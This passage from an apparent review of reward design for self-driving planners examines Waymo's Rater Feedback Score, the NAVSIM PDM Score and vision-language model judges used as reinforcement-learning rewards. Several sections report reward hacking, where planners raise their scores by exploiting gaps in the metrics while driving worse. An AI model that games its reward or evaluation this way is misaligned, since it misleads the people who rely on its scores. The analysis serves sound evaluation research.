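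Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, avoided this by reordering the rules and replacing the ranking with a weighted sum. Rulebooks often put progress last, but the team moved it near the top so that the car would not learn to stand still. Progress and collision risk each have a weight of 1, driving style has 1/4 and comfort has 1/16. A collision or leaving the road ends the drive with a separate, much larger penalty. Four points of driving style can therefore make up for one lost point of progress, which a strict ranking would not allow.

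The cars had to cross simulated junctions without traffic lights. Adding the risk term reduced collisions from 35.5% to 19.6% of drives at half the maximum traffic density, and from 62.7% to 38.8% at the maximum. However, cars left the road more often, with the rate rising from almost zero to 7.3% and 12.8% respectively. Every version of the reward used the same ranked weights, so the experiment measures the effect of the risk term, not the ranking.

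Other researchers have tried to keep the ranking during training. *LPPG-RL* (2025) presents one such method and argues that searching through many sets of weights for one that respects strict priorities becomes impractical as the number of objectives grows. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) proves that ranked rewards still allow a single, unchanging policy that is best from every starting point. Training on a ranking is therefore possible in theory, but the best policy under that ranking may still be to keep the car parked.

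Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026), in another paper with the main title *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, train a network that predicts a separate range of returns for each objective. At each decision, the software removes the actions that are clearly worse for safety. It then filters the rest by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort, in that order, and picks at random from those left.

"Clearly worse" means worse by more than a set tolerance. Suppose a car at a junction has three options, and consider only safety and progress. Higher scores are better, and 0 is the best possible.

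| Action | Safety | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −2.8 |
| Creep forward | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Go | −0.9 | 0 |

With no tolerance, only waiting passes the safety filter. With a tolerance of 0.2, creeping forward also passes, and the car chooses it because it makes more progress. A tolerance of 1 lets the car go. The tolerance therefore partly sets the trade-off between safety and progress, as a weight would. The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues recommended rulebooks partly because they need no hand-set thresholds, but the new method requires one for each objective.

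The team compared this method with a standard one trained on a weighted sum, with weights like those in the 2025 paper. The table shows results at new junctions.

| Training | Collisions, half density | Collisions, full density | Success, full density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 24.8% | 53.8% | 43.4% |
| Full ranking, tolerance 0.4 | 21.7% | 51.2% | 45.5% |
| Full ranking, tolerance 0.2 | 17.5% | 35.3% | 63.7% |
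| Partial ranking, tolerance 0.2 | 16.1% | 34.3% | 64.2% |

With the smaller tolerance, the ranked policy did much better than the weighted sum. With the larger one, it lost most of that advantage in heavy traffic, where a bigger weighted-sum network succeeded more often, at 49.8%. The benefit of ranking therefore depends on the tolerance as well as the order of the rules. Not ranking risk against lane keeping made little difference, which supports Censi and colleagues' advice to specify only the priorities that matter. The researchers trained each policy only three times, and the weighted-sum results varied widely between runs. Putting safety first does not give a car the skill to avoid collisions, so even the best policies crashed in about a third of drives in heavy traffic.

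Neither study asked people to judge the driving, so the lower collision rates do not show whether the cars seemed more reasonable. The crowd unanimously chose a drive that briefly strayed over the line, which suggests that people apply tolerances too. Designers could try to learn these tolerances from such judgements, but the values could not be copied directly from one method to the other. Helou and colleagues measured violations in finished drives, whereas Abouelazm and colleagues set their tolerance relative to the spread of the network's predictions, so a value of 0.2 does not correspond to a fixed number of centimetres over the line.

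## Expert ratings of trajectories used as a reward

Helou and colleagues asked a crowd which of two drives was more reasonable. Waymo instead had trained raters rate each trajectory out of 10. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting dataset and the Rater Feedback Score, a formula that extends the raters' ratings to trajectories they never saw. Researchers who entered Waymo's 2025 competition on the dataset soon began using the score as a reward.

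### Three trajectories for each rare scene

The dataset has 4,021 driving segments, each 20 seconds long, with views from eight cameras. Waymo wanted situations that drivers rarely encounter, such as a flock of birds on the road or someone falling off a scooter. From one batch of 6.4 million miles of recordings, Waymo used rules and language models to pick out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly 0.03% of the total.

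For each segment, a labeller watches the whole video, determines the right decision, and picks the moment when the car had to make it. Under the instructions, this should be the earliest frame in which the event is visible, but the car should also have already started to respond. The models being tested receive the car's previous four seconds of motion, which may show that it has begun to brake or swerve. The test is therefore weaker evidence of whether a model would detect the hazard without that hint.

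Traffic-prediction software then generates up to 64 trajectories for the next five seconds. It sorts them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and passes on a varied sample, usually fewer than 12. The raters choose three of these to score. At least one must show good driving, and the other two should be different manoeuvres that may be worse.

The raters can see how each trajectory would have fitted in with what everyone else did next. This helps them spot collisions, but it also gives them hindsight. If a driver slows for a child at the kerb and the child stays put, a rater may judge the braking needless, even though the driver couldn't have known whether the child would step out.

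Waymo published the ratings for 479 segments, covering about 1,400 trajectories. It keeps the ratings for another 1,505 segments hidden and uses them to score the models that researchers submit. The remaining 2,037 segments are for training and have no ratings.

### Points off for five kinds of fault

Each trajectory starts with 10 points, and raters deduct points for faults.

| Dimension | Examples of faults | Deduction |
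|---|---|---|
| Safety | A collision or near miss | 2 |
| Legality | Breaking a traffic law, or failing to make way for an emergency vehicle | 2 |
| Reaction time | Responding too late | 2 |
| Braking necessity | Unnecessary, sudden or overcautious braking | 1 |
| Efficiency | Hesitation, pointless lane changes, overreacting to distant traffic | 1 |

Deductions are added together. If the scoring rules are applied literally, a trajectory that hits a pedestrian but has no other fault scores 8. A trajectory that brakes late but causes no harm gets the same score, as does one that brakes needlessly and also hesitates. Xu and colleagues regard 6 as the lowest score for a safe and feasible trajectory, so the trajectory that hits the pedestrian would count as safe and feasible.

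Raters presumably don't mark collisions this way. The instructions allow them to deduct more for more serious faults, but mention this only for trajectories with several faults. A collision will often involve a late reaction as well, in which case the rater could deduct more. All five standard deductions together leave 2 points, so any lower mark must come from the rater's discretion or from counting a fault more than once. The scheme thus relies on raters' tacit judgement for the worst driving, where the fixed deductions are least adequate. The 2025 paper gives no figures for how closely raters agreed, so it is hard to know how consistently they used this discretion.

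None of the five dimensions covers courtesy. In the side-road merge, a driver who holds their speed commits no listed fault, while one who slows to let the waiting car in might lose a point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. A considerate rater might not deduct the point, but the scheme has no way to reward the courtesy. The only comfort fault listed is sudden braking, with no mention of rough steering.

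### From three marks to a score for any plan

A model's plan will almost never match a marked trajectory exactly, so the formula allows some distance. It compares the plan with each marked trajectory, called a reference, at three and five seconds:

score from one reference = s × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0)

Here s is the raters' mark, and m is the larger of two ratios, the sideways error divided by the sideways limit and the lengthwise error divided by the lengthwise limit. When the reference starts at 11 m/s (about 40 km/h) or faster, the limits are as follows.

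| Time | Sideways limit | Lengthwise limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |
| 5 seconds | 1.8 m | 7.2 m |

The limits shrink at lower speeds, down to half these values below 1.4 m/s. A plan within both limits gets the full score, and the score of a plan outside them falls tenfold for each further multiple of the limit. The software takes the highest score from any reference at each of the two times, averages the two scores, and raises any result below 4 to 4. A model's overall score is the average over 11 types of scene.

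Suppose the best reference has a mark of 10 and starts faster than 11 m/s. A plan is inside the limits at three seconds but 2.7 m off to the side at five:

- At 3 seconds: 10
- At 5 seconds: m = 2.7/1.8 = 1.5, so the score is 10 × 0.1^0.5 = 3.16
- Average: (10 + 3.16)/2 = 6.58, if no other reference gives a higher score

A plan that is 90 cm over the limit at one moment loses 3.42 points, more than a rater's standard deduction for a safety fault. The formula deducts the same amount whether the plan strays towards an empty lane or a cyclist.

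Within the limits, the formula ignores differences that people would care about. For example, if the ideal trajectory brakes steadily from 11 m/s and stops after five seconds, 3 m short of a pedestrian, a plan that brakes at 1.75 m/s² instead of 2.2 is 2 m further on after three seconds and 5.6 m further on after five. That plan hits the pedestrian but still scores 10. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the competition's web page, attributes the generous lengthwise limit to the difficulty of judging depth from camera images.

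The raters might have rated a trajectory that hits the pedestrian, but whether that would help depends on which version of the rules applies. Xu and colleagues' formula takes the highest score, so the plan would still get a 10. The version on the web page matches a plan to the closest reference trajectory, which could give it the low score it deserves.

Because of the same tolerance, the score can fail to reward courtesy. Suppose the car on the main road slows at 0.5 m/s² to let the other driver in. After five seconds, it is 6.25 m behind where it would have been at a steady speed, which is within the limit. If the reference trajectory holds its speed, a car that makes room therefore gets the same score as one that doesn't.

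### Poutine and AutoVLA

To turn the score into a reward, most teams use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model produces several plans for the same scene, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely:

advantage of a plan = (its score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four plans score 10, 6.58, 4 and 4, their advantages are about 1.57, 0.18, −0.87 and −0.87. The designer doesn't set separate weights for safety and efficiency, because the raters have already combined them in a single score.

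Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025), in *Poutine*, used this method and placed first on the competition's leaderboard. Poutine is a vision-language model that takes camera images and text and outputs the car's future positions as text. The team first trained it to imitate 83 hours of Japanese driving and 11 hours from Waymo's dataset, then used reinforcement learning on the 479 marked scenes. It scored 7.986 on the hidden test scenes.

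*AutoVLA*, by Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes a similar model, which scored 7.556. For the competition, the model's reward was based on the average distance between its planned path and the path the recorded car took. Xu and colleagues report that both models benefited from reinforcement learning, but that Poutine gained much more, mainly because of its reward.

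A good argument for using raters' marks is that a recorded path shows only one thing a driver did, so a reward for staying close to it treats sensible alternatives as errors. Across 19 submissions to the competition, Xu and colleagues found only a mild relationship between closeness to the recorded path and the Rater Feedback Score. One entry, WayNet, was among the closest to the recorded paths, but its Rater Feedback Score was well below most others.

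Comparing Poutine with AutoVLA adds little to this argument, because the models differed in much more than their rewards. AutoVLA learned from two other driving datasets instead of the Japanese one, and the teams used different prompts and written explanations of the driving. Poutine had about four-fifths of its lead before any reinforcement learning, when it scored 7.91, and the reward added roughly 0.08. Leaving out the Japanese recordings had about twice that effect, lowering the imitation-trained model's score on the published scenes from 8.12 to 7.95.

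### The same reward in other models

In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), from the carmaker Li Auto and two universities, made a fairer comparison by training several models on the same Waymo recordings and then giving them all a reward based on the raters' marks. They used 338 marked scenes for training and kept 100 for testing. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMA*, also tested a model before and after training on the marks.

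| Model | Test scenes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Hidden test set | 7.91 | 7.99 |
| DriveMA, raters' marks as the only reward | Hidden test set | 7.89 | 8.01 |
| AutoVLA, retrained by Lu and colleagues | 100 held-out scenes | 6.74 | 6.79 |
| ReCogDrive, retrained by Lu and colleagues | 100 held-out scenes | 7.40 | 7.71 |
| DIAL, Lu and colleagues' own model | 100 held-out scenes | 7.70 | 8.21 |

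AutoVLA gained only 0.04 with the reward that supposedly explained Poutine's success, so rewarding the raters' marks is not enough to guarantee a large gain. Because the retrained version was a weaker model than the one in the competition, the result doesn't show what the original would have gained.

Lu and colleagues blame a lack of variety in the proposed plans. A model trained to imitate one recorded path per scene tends to propose slight variations on a single manoeuvre. These get similar scores, which leaves GRPO little difference in reward to learn from. When the researchers drew 128 plans per scene from each of the four other models and kept the best, the average score of those best plans was still below the recorded drives' 8.13.

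DIAL receives an instruction for each plan it makes, such as to turn left, change lanes or slow down. It makes two plans for each of eight instructions, so the plans in each group differ meaningfully. Choosing the best of 128 such plans gave a score of 9.14 even before reinforcement learning. When the researchers trained the model with only one instruction per group, its score peaked between 7.73 and 7.99 and then fell.

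This explanation fits the results, but the gains in the last three rows of the table are probably too high because Lu and colleagues reported each model at its best-scoring checkpoint on the 100 held-out scenes. This favours checkpoints that scored well partly by chance.

Rawal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *NORD*, suspect that part of the problem is GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which shrinks the advantages in scenes where a model's plans differ most in quality. They removed the division and scored 7.709 on the hidden test set, using about 450 rated scenes and far less imitation data than Poutine.

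### Above eight

By late 2026 the best published scores on the hidden test set had passed 8. DriveMA reached 8.079 in May with a reward that combined the raters' marks with two other terms. In October, Seo and Joa reported 8.135 in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026). They started from Alpamayo 1.5, a successor to NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. They left the model unchanged and trained a small controller that sets how strongly the written reasoning influences the path.

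The controller raised Alpamayo 1.5's score only from 8.24 to 8.30 on 358 marked scenes that Seo and Joa had kept out of training. As with Poutine, most of the score came from the model they started with. *NativeDrive* (2026) reports 7.86 without reinforcement learning, the highest score among the methods it lists in that category, but Poutine had already reached 7.91 before its reinforcement learning began.

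These results do not show that the models now drive better than people, even where they exceed the 8.13 for the recorded drives. Lu and colleagues describe DIAL's 9.14 as surpassing the human drive, but they reached it by using the raters' marks to pick the best of 128 plans, which a car on the road cannot do. DIAL's score of 8.21 for a single plan covers only 100 scenes. The leaderboard scores come from the hidden scenes, while the 8.13 comes from the published ones. The recordings are also not purely human, because Waymo took them from a mixture of manual and autonomous driving. Even if the scenes matched, a difference of 0.1 would be hard to interpret on a scale where one needless brake lowers the score by a whole point.

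### Scoring higher without driving better

Lu and colleagues identify two ways for a policy to exploit the score. The formula checks the plan only at three and five seconds, so the car's position between those times doesn't affect the score. It also counts only the highest-scoring reference, so a model can learn to aim for whichever highly rated trajectory is easiest to match in the training scenes. In one of their runs, the score kept rising on the training scenes, to 8.16, while it fell on the held-out scenes. They call this the standard sign of reward hacking, but with only 338 training scenes, a model could produce the same pattern by memorising them.

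They changed the reward to close both gaps. It now checks the plan at every second and adds up the scores from all three references, giving much more weight to those with higher marks. The weights are proportional to e^(0.3 × mark), so references marked 10, 6 and 4 get weights of 0.68, 0.21 and 0.11. If the three trajectories are far apart, the reward for matching each one changes as follows.

| Reference matched | Original score | Lu and colleagues' reward |
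|---|---|---|
| Marked 10 | 10 | 6.8 |
| Marked 6 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Marked 4 | 4 | 0.5 |

The new reward makes an acceptable but second-best manoeuvre worth less than a fifth of the best one. Training with it raised the held-out score from the original reward's 7.99 to 8.21. A version that only added the extra checks scored 7.97. The extra checks may still be useful, because the held-out score was the standard Rater Feedback Score, which ignores the same moments as the original reward and so could not reflect a smoother path between three and five seconds.

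DriveMA is a clearer case of a quality that got worse because the reward left it out. The model states a decision in words, such as "accelerate", and then plans a path. Before reinforcement learning, the path matched the stated decision 91.3% of the time. With the raters' marks as the only reward, the score rose but the match rate fell to 88.5%. Adding a reward for consistency raised the match rate to 98.8%. A mismatch would matter to a passenger or an engineer who relied on the stated decision, but the raters could not have penalised it because they had marked only trajectories.

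### Manoeuvres without a mark

Three references cannot cover every reasonable response to a scene. In one case from Xu and colleagues, some of the raters' reference trajectories stayed in the lane and others changed lanes. A model's plan passed between the two at high speed and received the minimum score of 4. In another case, every reference turned left and the plan turned right, which also scored 4. Both plans may deserve the minimum, but a good manoeuvre that the raters hadn't included would get the same score.

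The minimum also weakens the reward. With a best mark of 10, a plan that is 40% over a limit at both times already scores the minimum of 4. At five seconds, that means about 2.5 m to the side. Larger errors don't lower the score further, so swerving onto an empty verge and swerving into oncoming traffic can earn the same reward. If every plan in a group scores 4, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that scene. In Xu and colleagues' version, even a plan that exactly follows a trajectory marked 1 receives 4.

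Giving unmarked plans no credit at all would probably penalize some acceptable ones. Adding more references would help more, but a trained rater has to spend time on each one.

### Plans that nobody drives

The Rater Feedback Score is an open-loop test, meaning that it evaluates the model's plan without carrying it out. The model plans five seconds of driving from a single moment. In a closed-loop test, the car follows its plan, observes the result and plans again, so small errors can build up. Xu and colleagues chose an open-loop test because simulating realistic camera images for every possible path takes too much computation.

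The supplement to the conference version of *WOD-E2E* (2026) later checked the marks in a simulator where other vehicles react. The simulated car followed each marked trajectory while collisions, departures from the road, progress and similar measures were recorded. The trajectory with the highest Rater Feedback Score was also the best by these measures 82% of the time, compared with 51% for the one closest to the recorded path. The paper concludes that the score is a reliable proxy for safety in closed-loop driving.

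That conclusion goes too far. The car followed trajectories the raters had marked, so the experiment tested the marks but not the formula that extends them to other plans. The car also never replanned. The experiment's measures closely resemble those in the PDM Score, which the same researchers criticise as unsuited to rare events. The result is good evidence that trained raters can recognise a crash or a lack of progress, but the experiment did not test the judgements that rules miss, which were the reason for asking people.

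Seo and Joa's experiments suggest that a model can do better on an open-loop test yet drive worse. When they switched off the influence of Alpamayo 1.5's written reasoning, the error between its open-loop plans and the recorded drives fell by 3.3%. But when the model drove through 300 scenes in a simulator built from real drives, its at-fault collisions rose from 13 to 21. The sample was small, and the open-loop test measured distance to the recorded path rather than the raters' marks. Nobody has yet reported the same comparison for a car trained on the Rater Feedback Score.

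## A benchmark score used as a reward and checked against human preferences

Software can calculate a rule-based score for any plan in any recorded scene, without the human raters that the Rater Feedback Score needs. One of the most widely used such scores is the PDM Score, which Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) introduced in *NAVSIM*, a benchmark for planners that use camera and laser-scanner data.

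### Two gates and an average

The planner under test sees one moment from a recorded drive and plans the next four seconds. A simulated controller then steers a simple model of a car along the plan, with human replay for the surrounding traffic. Software gives the result five subscores between 0 and 1 and combines them:

PDM Score = no collision × on the road × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

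The first two subscores can reduce the whole score. Leaving the road or causing a collision with another road user makes it zero, and hitting a static object halves it. Time to collision and comfort are each scored 0 or 1. A plan gets 1 for time to collision if it always keeps a minimum safety margin, and 1 for comfort if acceleration and jerk stay within fixed limits.

Progress is the only subscore that varies smoothly. It compares the distance the plan covers with the distance that PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner given perfect information about the scene, could safely cover. If PDM-Closed could move less than 5 metres, as in a queue, any plan that passes the gates gets full marks for progress.

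The table compares four plans that pass both gates.

| Plan | Time to collision | Progress | Comfort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick but uncomfortable | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | (5 + 5 + 0)/12 = 0.83 |
| Slower and comfortable | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | (5 + 3 + 2)/12 = 0.83 |
| Quick but too close to others | 0 | 1.0 | 1 | (0 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.58 |
| Stationary on a clear road | 1 | 0 | 1 | (5 + 0 + 2)/12 = 0.58 |

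The first two plans tie, so breaking a comfort limit lowers the score as much as losing 40% of the possible progress. Once a plan has broken the limit, harsher driving doesn't lower the score any further. The last two plans also tie, although most passengers would find one dull and the other frightening.

A crash scores zero, only one point below a perfect drive. Under Knox and colleagues' risk test, a car that would score 7/12 by staying still would score higher on average by setting out, as long as its chance of crashing in the next four seconds was below 5/12, or about 42%. A more realistic choice is between a safe plan with 80% progress, which scores 11/12, and a riskier plan that gets full marks unless it crashes. The riskier plan has the higher expected score if its chance of crashing is below about 8%.

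Dauner and colleagues took the weights in NAVSIM's score from PDM-Closed and an earlier competition. They found that equal weights would not have changed the order of the top three entries in NAVSIM's first competition. That is reassuring for ranking existing planners, but a planner trained on the score can make trade-offs that none of those entries made.

The recorded human drivers average 94.8 out of 100. They never caused a collision or left the road, and almost never broke a comfort limit. They lost almost all their points on progress, because they covered only 87.5% of the distance that PDM-Closed could have. A planner can therefore outscore them just by driving further than they chose to. The planner in *Driving on Registers* (2026) has reached 94.6.

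Dauner and colleagues also removed every scene in which the human driver scored below 80, to exclude labelling errors and ensure that each scene had an acceptable solution. This probably also removed some scenes in which the driver had good reason to break a rule, where a rule-based score most needs checking.

### Waiving the rules that people break

The original score ignores traffic lights and the direction of travel. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe an extended version that makes both of them gates. It also adds lane keeping and a check that successive plans are consistent, so the average becomes:

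(5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × lane keeping + 2 × comfort + 2 × consistency) / 16

*CodeWAM* (2026) gives the thresholds for two of the new rules. A car fails lane keeping if it stays more than half a metre from the centre of its route for two seconds, not counting junctions. It gets half the score for direction if it travels between 2 and 6 metres in an oncoming lane within one second, and zero if it travels farther.

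A driver who pulls out to pass a parked van can break both rules, and an error in the map can make ordinary driving look like a violation. Cao and colleagues therefore added a filter that waives a rule for every plan in a scene if the human driver broke that rule in the recording.

The filter is a crude substitute for judging whether the driver had a good reason. If the driver briefly crossed the line to pass a van, a plan that stays in the oncoming lane for all four seconds also gets full marks for direction. According to *CodeWAM*, the waiver applies only if the human scored zero. A plan that copies a driver who travelled 3 metres in the oncoming lane therefore gets half marks, while one that copies a driver who travelled 7 metres there gets full marks. The filter also rarely helps a plan that copies a driver who slowed down out of caution, because slowing down usually lowers the progress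 score without reducing it to zero.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that human driving is not always a gold standard and that the filter could hide real failures. The filter's details also affect published results. *DriveFuture* (2026) uses separate names for scores from before and after a correction to the filter.

### How the score became a reward

PDM-Closed originally used the score for planning, generating several trajectories and picking the one that scored highest. Dauner and colleagues then made the score a benchmark. Hydra-MDP, which won their 2024 competition, used a network trained to predict the subscores of many sample trajectories. It chose a path using these predictions and a measure of similarity to human driving. It scored 91.3, compared with about 84 for the best planners trained only by imitation.

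The PDM Score was easy to adapt as a reinforcement-learning reward because software can compute it for every plan a model proposes in each of NAVSIM's 103,000 training scenes. ReCogDrive and NORD, two of the models in the previous section, were trained this way. *FlowR2A* (2026) also uses the score both to construct rewards and to evaluate the result. By October 2026, the planner described in *PlanWAM* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had reached 93.8 on the original score and 90.9 on the extended one.

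### Planners before and after training on the score

In *When the Score Becomes the Target* (September 2026), Zhu, Qu and colleagues examined whether such gains still mean better driving. They compared published planners before and after their developers had optimised them for the PDM Score or something close to it. Four of the pairs below are the same model before and after reinforcement learning. The DiffusionDrive pair is two successive releases, the second of which added reinforcement learning. GTRS-Dense learned to predict the score, and TOAD searches for a high-scoring path while driving, without retraining the underlying planner.

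Heading jitter, in the last column, adds up the changes in how sharply the planned path turns from one half-second to the next, so a path that wobbles from side to side has a high value.

| Planner | PDM Score | Correct direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, small | 86.3 → 90.5 | 98.0 → 96.7 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive, large | 86.9 → 90.3 | 98.0 → 97.4 | 85.7 → 83.2 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
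| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 98.7 → 98.5 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 → 90.9 | 98.1 → 96.8 | 86.0 → 84.0 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| NORD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 94.6 → 96.3 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 0.99 → 0.78 |
| GTRS-Dense | 89.3 → 90.3 | 98.5 → 98.1 | 87.5 → 86.6 | 0.48 → 0.50 |
| TOAD | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.9 → 96.5 | 84.9 → 84.0 | 0.39 → 0.25 |

Every score rose, though TOAD's gain is too small to distinguish from chance. Lane keeping and driving in the correct direction each got worse in six of the seven pairs, although Qwen-Drive's change on the direction measure is also within the margin of error. NORD improved on all four measures. It started with by far the lowest score, so it had more basic mistakes to correct.

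Zhu and colleagues traced the mismatch to three features of the scoring. The simplest is that the original score doesn't measure driving against the traffic. They constructed 42 pairs of trajectories that were nearly identical in everything the score does measure, but one trajectory in each pair went against the traffic for an average of 8.8 metres. The average difference in score was 0.00002.

Another weakness is the score's use of pass marks. Plans failed on comfort in only 0.14% of the planners' test results, so nearly every plan gets the 2 points out of 12 for comfort, and the term gives almost no reason to drive more gently. One of the six comfort checks, on sideways acceleration, can never fail because the simulated car's sideways acceleration is always zero. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several of DiffusionDrive's candidate paths tied for the highest score, though some wobbled far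 more than others.

The simulated controller also smooths rough plans before the software scores them, so the score can miss their roughness. After reinforcement learning, the small ReCogDrive's peak planned acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s² on average, but the simulated car's peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. Smoothing DiffusionDrive's planned positions removed at least 70% of the heading jitter but changed the average score by less than 0.01.

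When the same plans were scored with the extended version, the small ReCogDrive's gain fell from 4.2 points to 1.9, and DiffusionDrive had no clear gain. The researchers also ran the four reinforcement-learning pairs on the official extended benchmark, which adds artificial camera views from positions near the recorded route, and only NORD clearly improved. The large ReCogDrive's pass rate for consistency between successive plans fell from 77% to 20% in the original scenes.

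### When the controller changes

The researchers then let five pairs drive in a simulator that produces new camera images as the car moves. The planners replanned every half-second in 288 short scenes, which the simulator's developers had selected because another planner had failed in them. In one version, a simulated controller followed each plan, as in NAVSIM. In the other, called playback, the car moved exactly as planned.

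| Planner | Score with controller | Score with playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, small | 58.0 → 79.8 | 68.8 → 45.2 |
| ReCogDrive, large | 62.8 → 78.6 | 69.0 → 49.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | 69.7 → 83.4 | 78.7 → 39.8 |
| NORD | 46.2 → 64.8 | 51.6 → 67.2 |
| TOAD | 84.3 → 91.6 | 76.1 → 85.4 |

All five planners gained from optimisation when run with the controller, but with playback three of them lost more than they had gained. With playback, the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road rose from 26 before reinforcement learning to 111 afterwards, while with the controller it fell from 66 to 27.

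After reinforcement learning, most of Qwen-Drive's plans in an earlier set of playback runs included slowing down. But in about two-thirds of the scenes, every new plan set a higher speed than the previous plan had set for the same moment. In one scene the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s and left the road within four seconds.

A real car has a controller and cannot jump to its planned position, so the first column of scores is probably the better guide to driving on a road. Zhu and colleagues accept that it is not a fault in the benchmark if a controller makes a planner work well. The reversal matters because it shows that three of the planners had come to depend on something that cannot be seen in the score.

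They conclude that once planners train on a score, a higher score is not enough to show that the driving has improved. Developers should look for omissions before they adopt a score as a target, report the measurements behind each pass mark, and test the score again on the plans that training produces. However, the study's measurements do not show how people would judge the driving, because a passenger would not feel a wobble that the controller had removed from the plan.

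### One expert judges 1,166 pairs

In October 2025, Song, Li and colleagues directly compared the extended score with human judgement in *DriveCritic*. They started with the trajectories of NAVSIM's trained human drivers, which lost points mainly for progress and lane keeping. They looked for scenes where those deductions seemed questionable and paired the human trajectory in each scene with an alternative from a fixed library.

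In some pairs, one trajectory left the centre of the lane but made at least 20 percentage points more progress. This was usually the human's trajectory, but the researchers included pairs with the roles reversed so that a model could not succeed by always choosing the one that left the centre. In the other pairs, the human had made little progress, and the alternative made at least 20 percentage points more and had perfect values for every other subscore.

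The main author, who had over five years of research experience in the field, labelled all 1,166 test pairs and discarded those that were too ambiguous to judge. The "expert preferences" in the test are therefore one person's, and the paper does not report how often a second expert would agree.

The extended score matched the expert's choice in 41.4% of pairs, which is worse than chance. This partly reflects how the researchers chose the pairs. In the 503 pairs that differed only in progress, the score always ranks the faster trajectory higher, but the expert preferred the human's slower one 304 times, so the score could match the expert in at most 40% of them. In the other pairs, failing lane keeping lowers the score as much as losing 40 percentage points of progress. If a driver moved over to pass a stopped vehicle, a path that stayed in lane and made 30 points less progress would score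 higher.

The 41.4% also appears to have been calculated without the human filter. With the filter, the recorded drivers would have a perfect lane-keeping score, but Song and colleagues report an average of 87% for them in the test scenes. The filter would have reversed the result wherever the human left the lane to make more progress, but it would not have helped with the cautious drivers.

### A vision-language model as the judge

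Song and colleagues then trained a vision-language model to make the choice itself. The model receives the view from three front cameras, a map showing both trajectories, the car's speed and acceleration, and the subscores for progress and lane keeping. It first learned from 1,100 examples with explanations written by GPT-5, which had been given the preferred answer. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward it for choosing correctly.

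The researchers labelled all the training pairs automatically. They assumed that the human trajectory was better in the lane-keeping pairs and had GPT-5 label the progress pairs, using instructions based on the expert's guidelines. GPT-5 matched the expert on 82% of the progress pairs in the test set with those instructions, and on 55% of all the test pairs without them. The two figures cover different sets of pairs, but they suggest that the expert could put part of this standard into words.

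The trained judge agreed with the expert 76.0% of the time, far more often than the rule-based score did. Always choosing the human trajectory would have done slightly better, matching the expert in 912 of the 1,166 pairs (78.2%). The judge is not told which trajectory is the human's, but a model could still do well on this test largely by recognising human driving. Swapping the order of the two trajectories also changed the judge's choice in 18% of pairs.

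### Deciding which rules apply

*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, June 2026), from a team at NVIDIA, uses the vision-language model more narrowly, to decide which of seven rules are relevant in the scene. Ordinary software then calculates the score from those rules alone. When a car moved into the opposite lane to get round a construction zone, the extended PDM Score penalised it heavily, but DriveJudge waived the rules that did not fit the situation and gave it full marks.

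To train the judge, the team searched a large collection of recorded drives for moments when human drivers scored badly on the rules. Annotators then judged only whether the driving was reasonable in the circumstances. They found it unreasonable in 15.3% of the 33,577 two-second samples. If the human filter in the extended score were applied to a similar mix of cases, it would usually be right to waive the rule, but about one in seven of the manoeuvres it excused would be bad driving.

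The researchers inferred from these answers which rules the model should ignore. If annotators called the driving reasonable but it scored badly on a rule, they treated that rule as irrelevant in that scene. On 1,083 test samples, the larger version of DriveJudge gave a reasonable sample a higher score than an unreasonable one about 79% of the time. The extended PDM Score did so 58% of the time, and chance would give 50%.

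The researchers then used reinforcement learning on training pairs from *DriveCritic* to improve the judge's choices between trajectories. They tested the judge on DriveCritic's test pairs, excluding 304 they considered ambiguous, such as a choice between creeping forward and staying still.

| Method | All 1,166 pairs | 862 clearer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Extended PDM Score | 41.4% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5 without extra training | 55.2% | 55.2% |
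| Always choosing the human trajectory | 78.2% | 70.5% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| DriveJudge, larger version | Not tested | 82.8% |

DriveJudge beats the shortcut of always choosing the human trajectory by 12 percentage points, which makes it much stronger evidence than DriveCritic's result that a model can learn such judgements. (The 70.5% comes from a method that picks whichever trajectory is closer to the recorded one, and so always picks the recording itself.)

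The two papers differ on where the labels came from. Sun, Xie and colleagues say GPT-4 drafted them and people checked them, while Song and colleagues say their main author labelled the whole test set. If GPT-4 did draft the labels, some of the agreement may be between one model and another.

The papers also cannot have calculated the extended PDM Score in the same way. A match rate of 41.4% means about 483 correct pairs out of 1,166. Even if every removed pair had been incorrect, the rate would have risen only to 56.0%, slightly below the reported 56.5%.

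When Sun, Xie and colleagues scored eight existing planners with DriveJudge, all eight scored higher than on the extended PDM Score, but only the third and fourth planners swapped places. DriveJudge therefore makes little difference to how planners rank, but it could matter more as a reward, because training depends on comparing different plans for the same scene.

### Could the judge be the reward?

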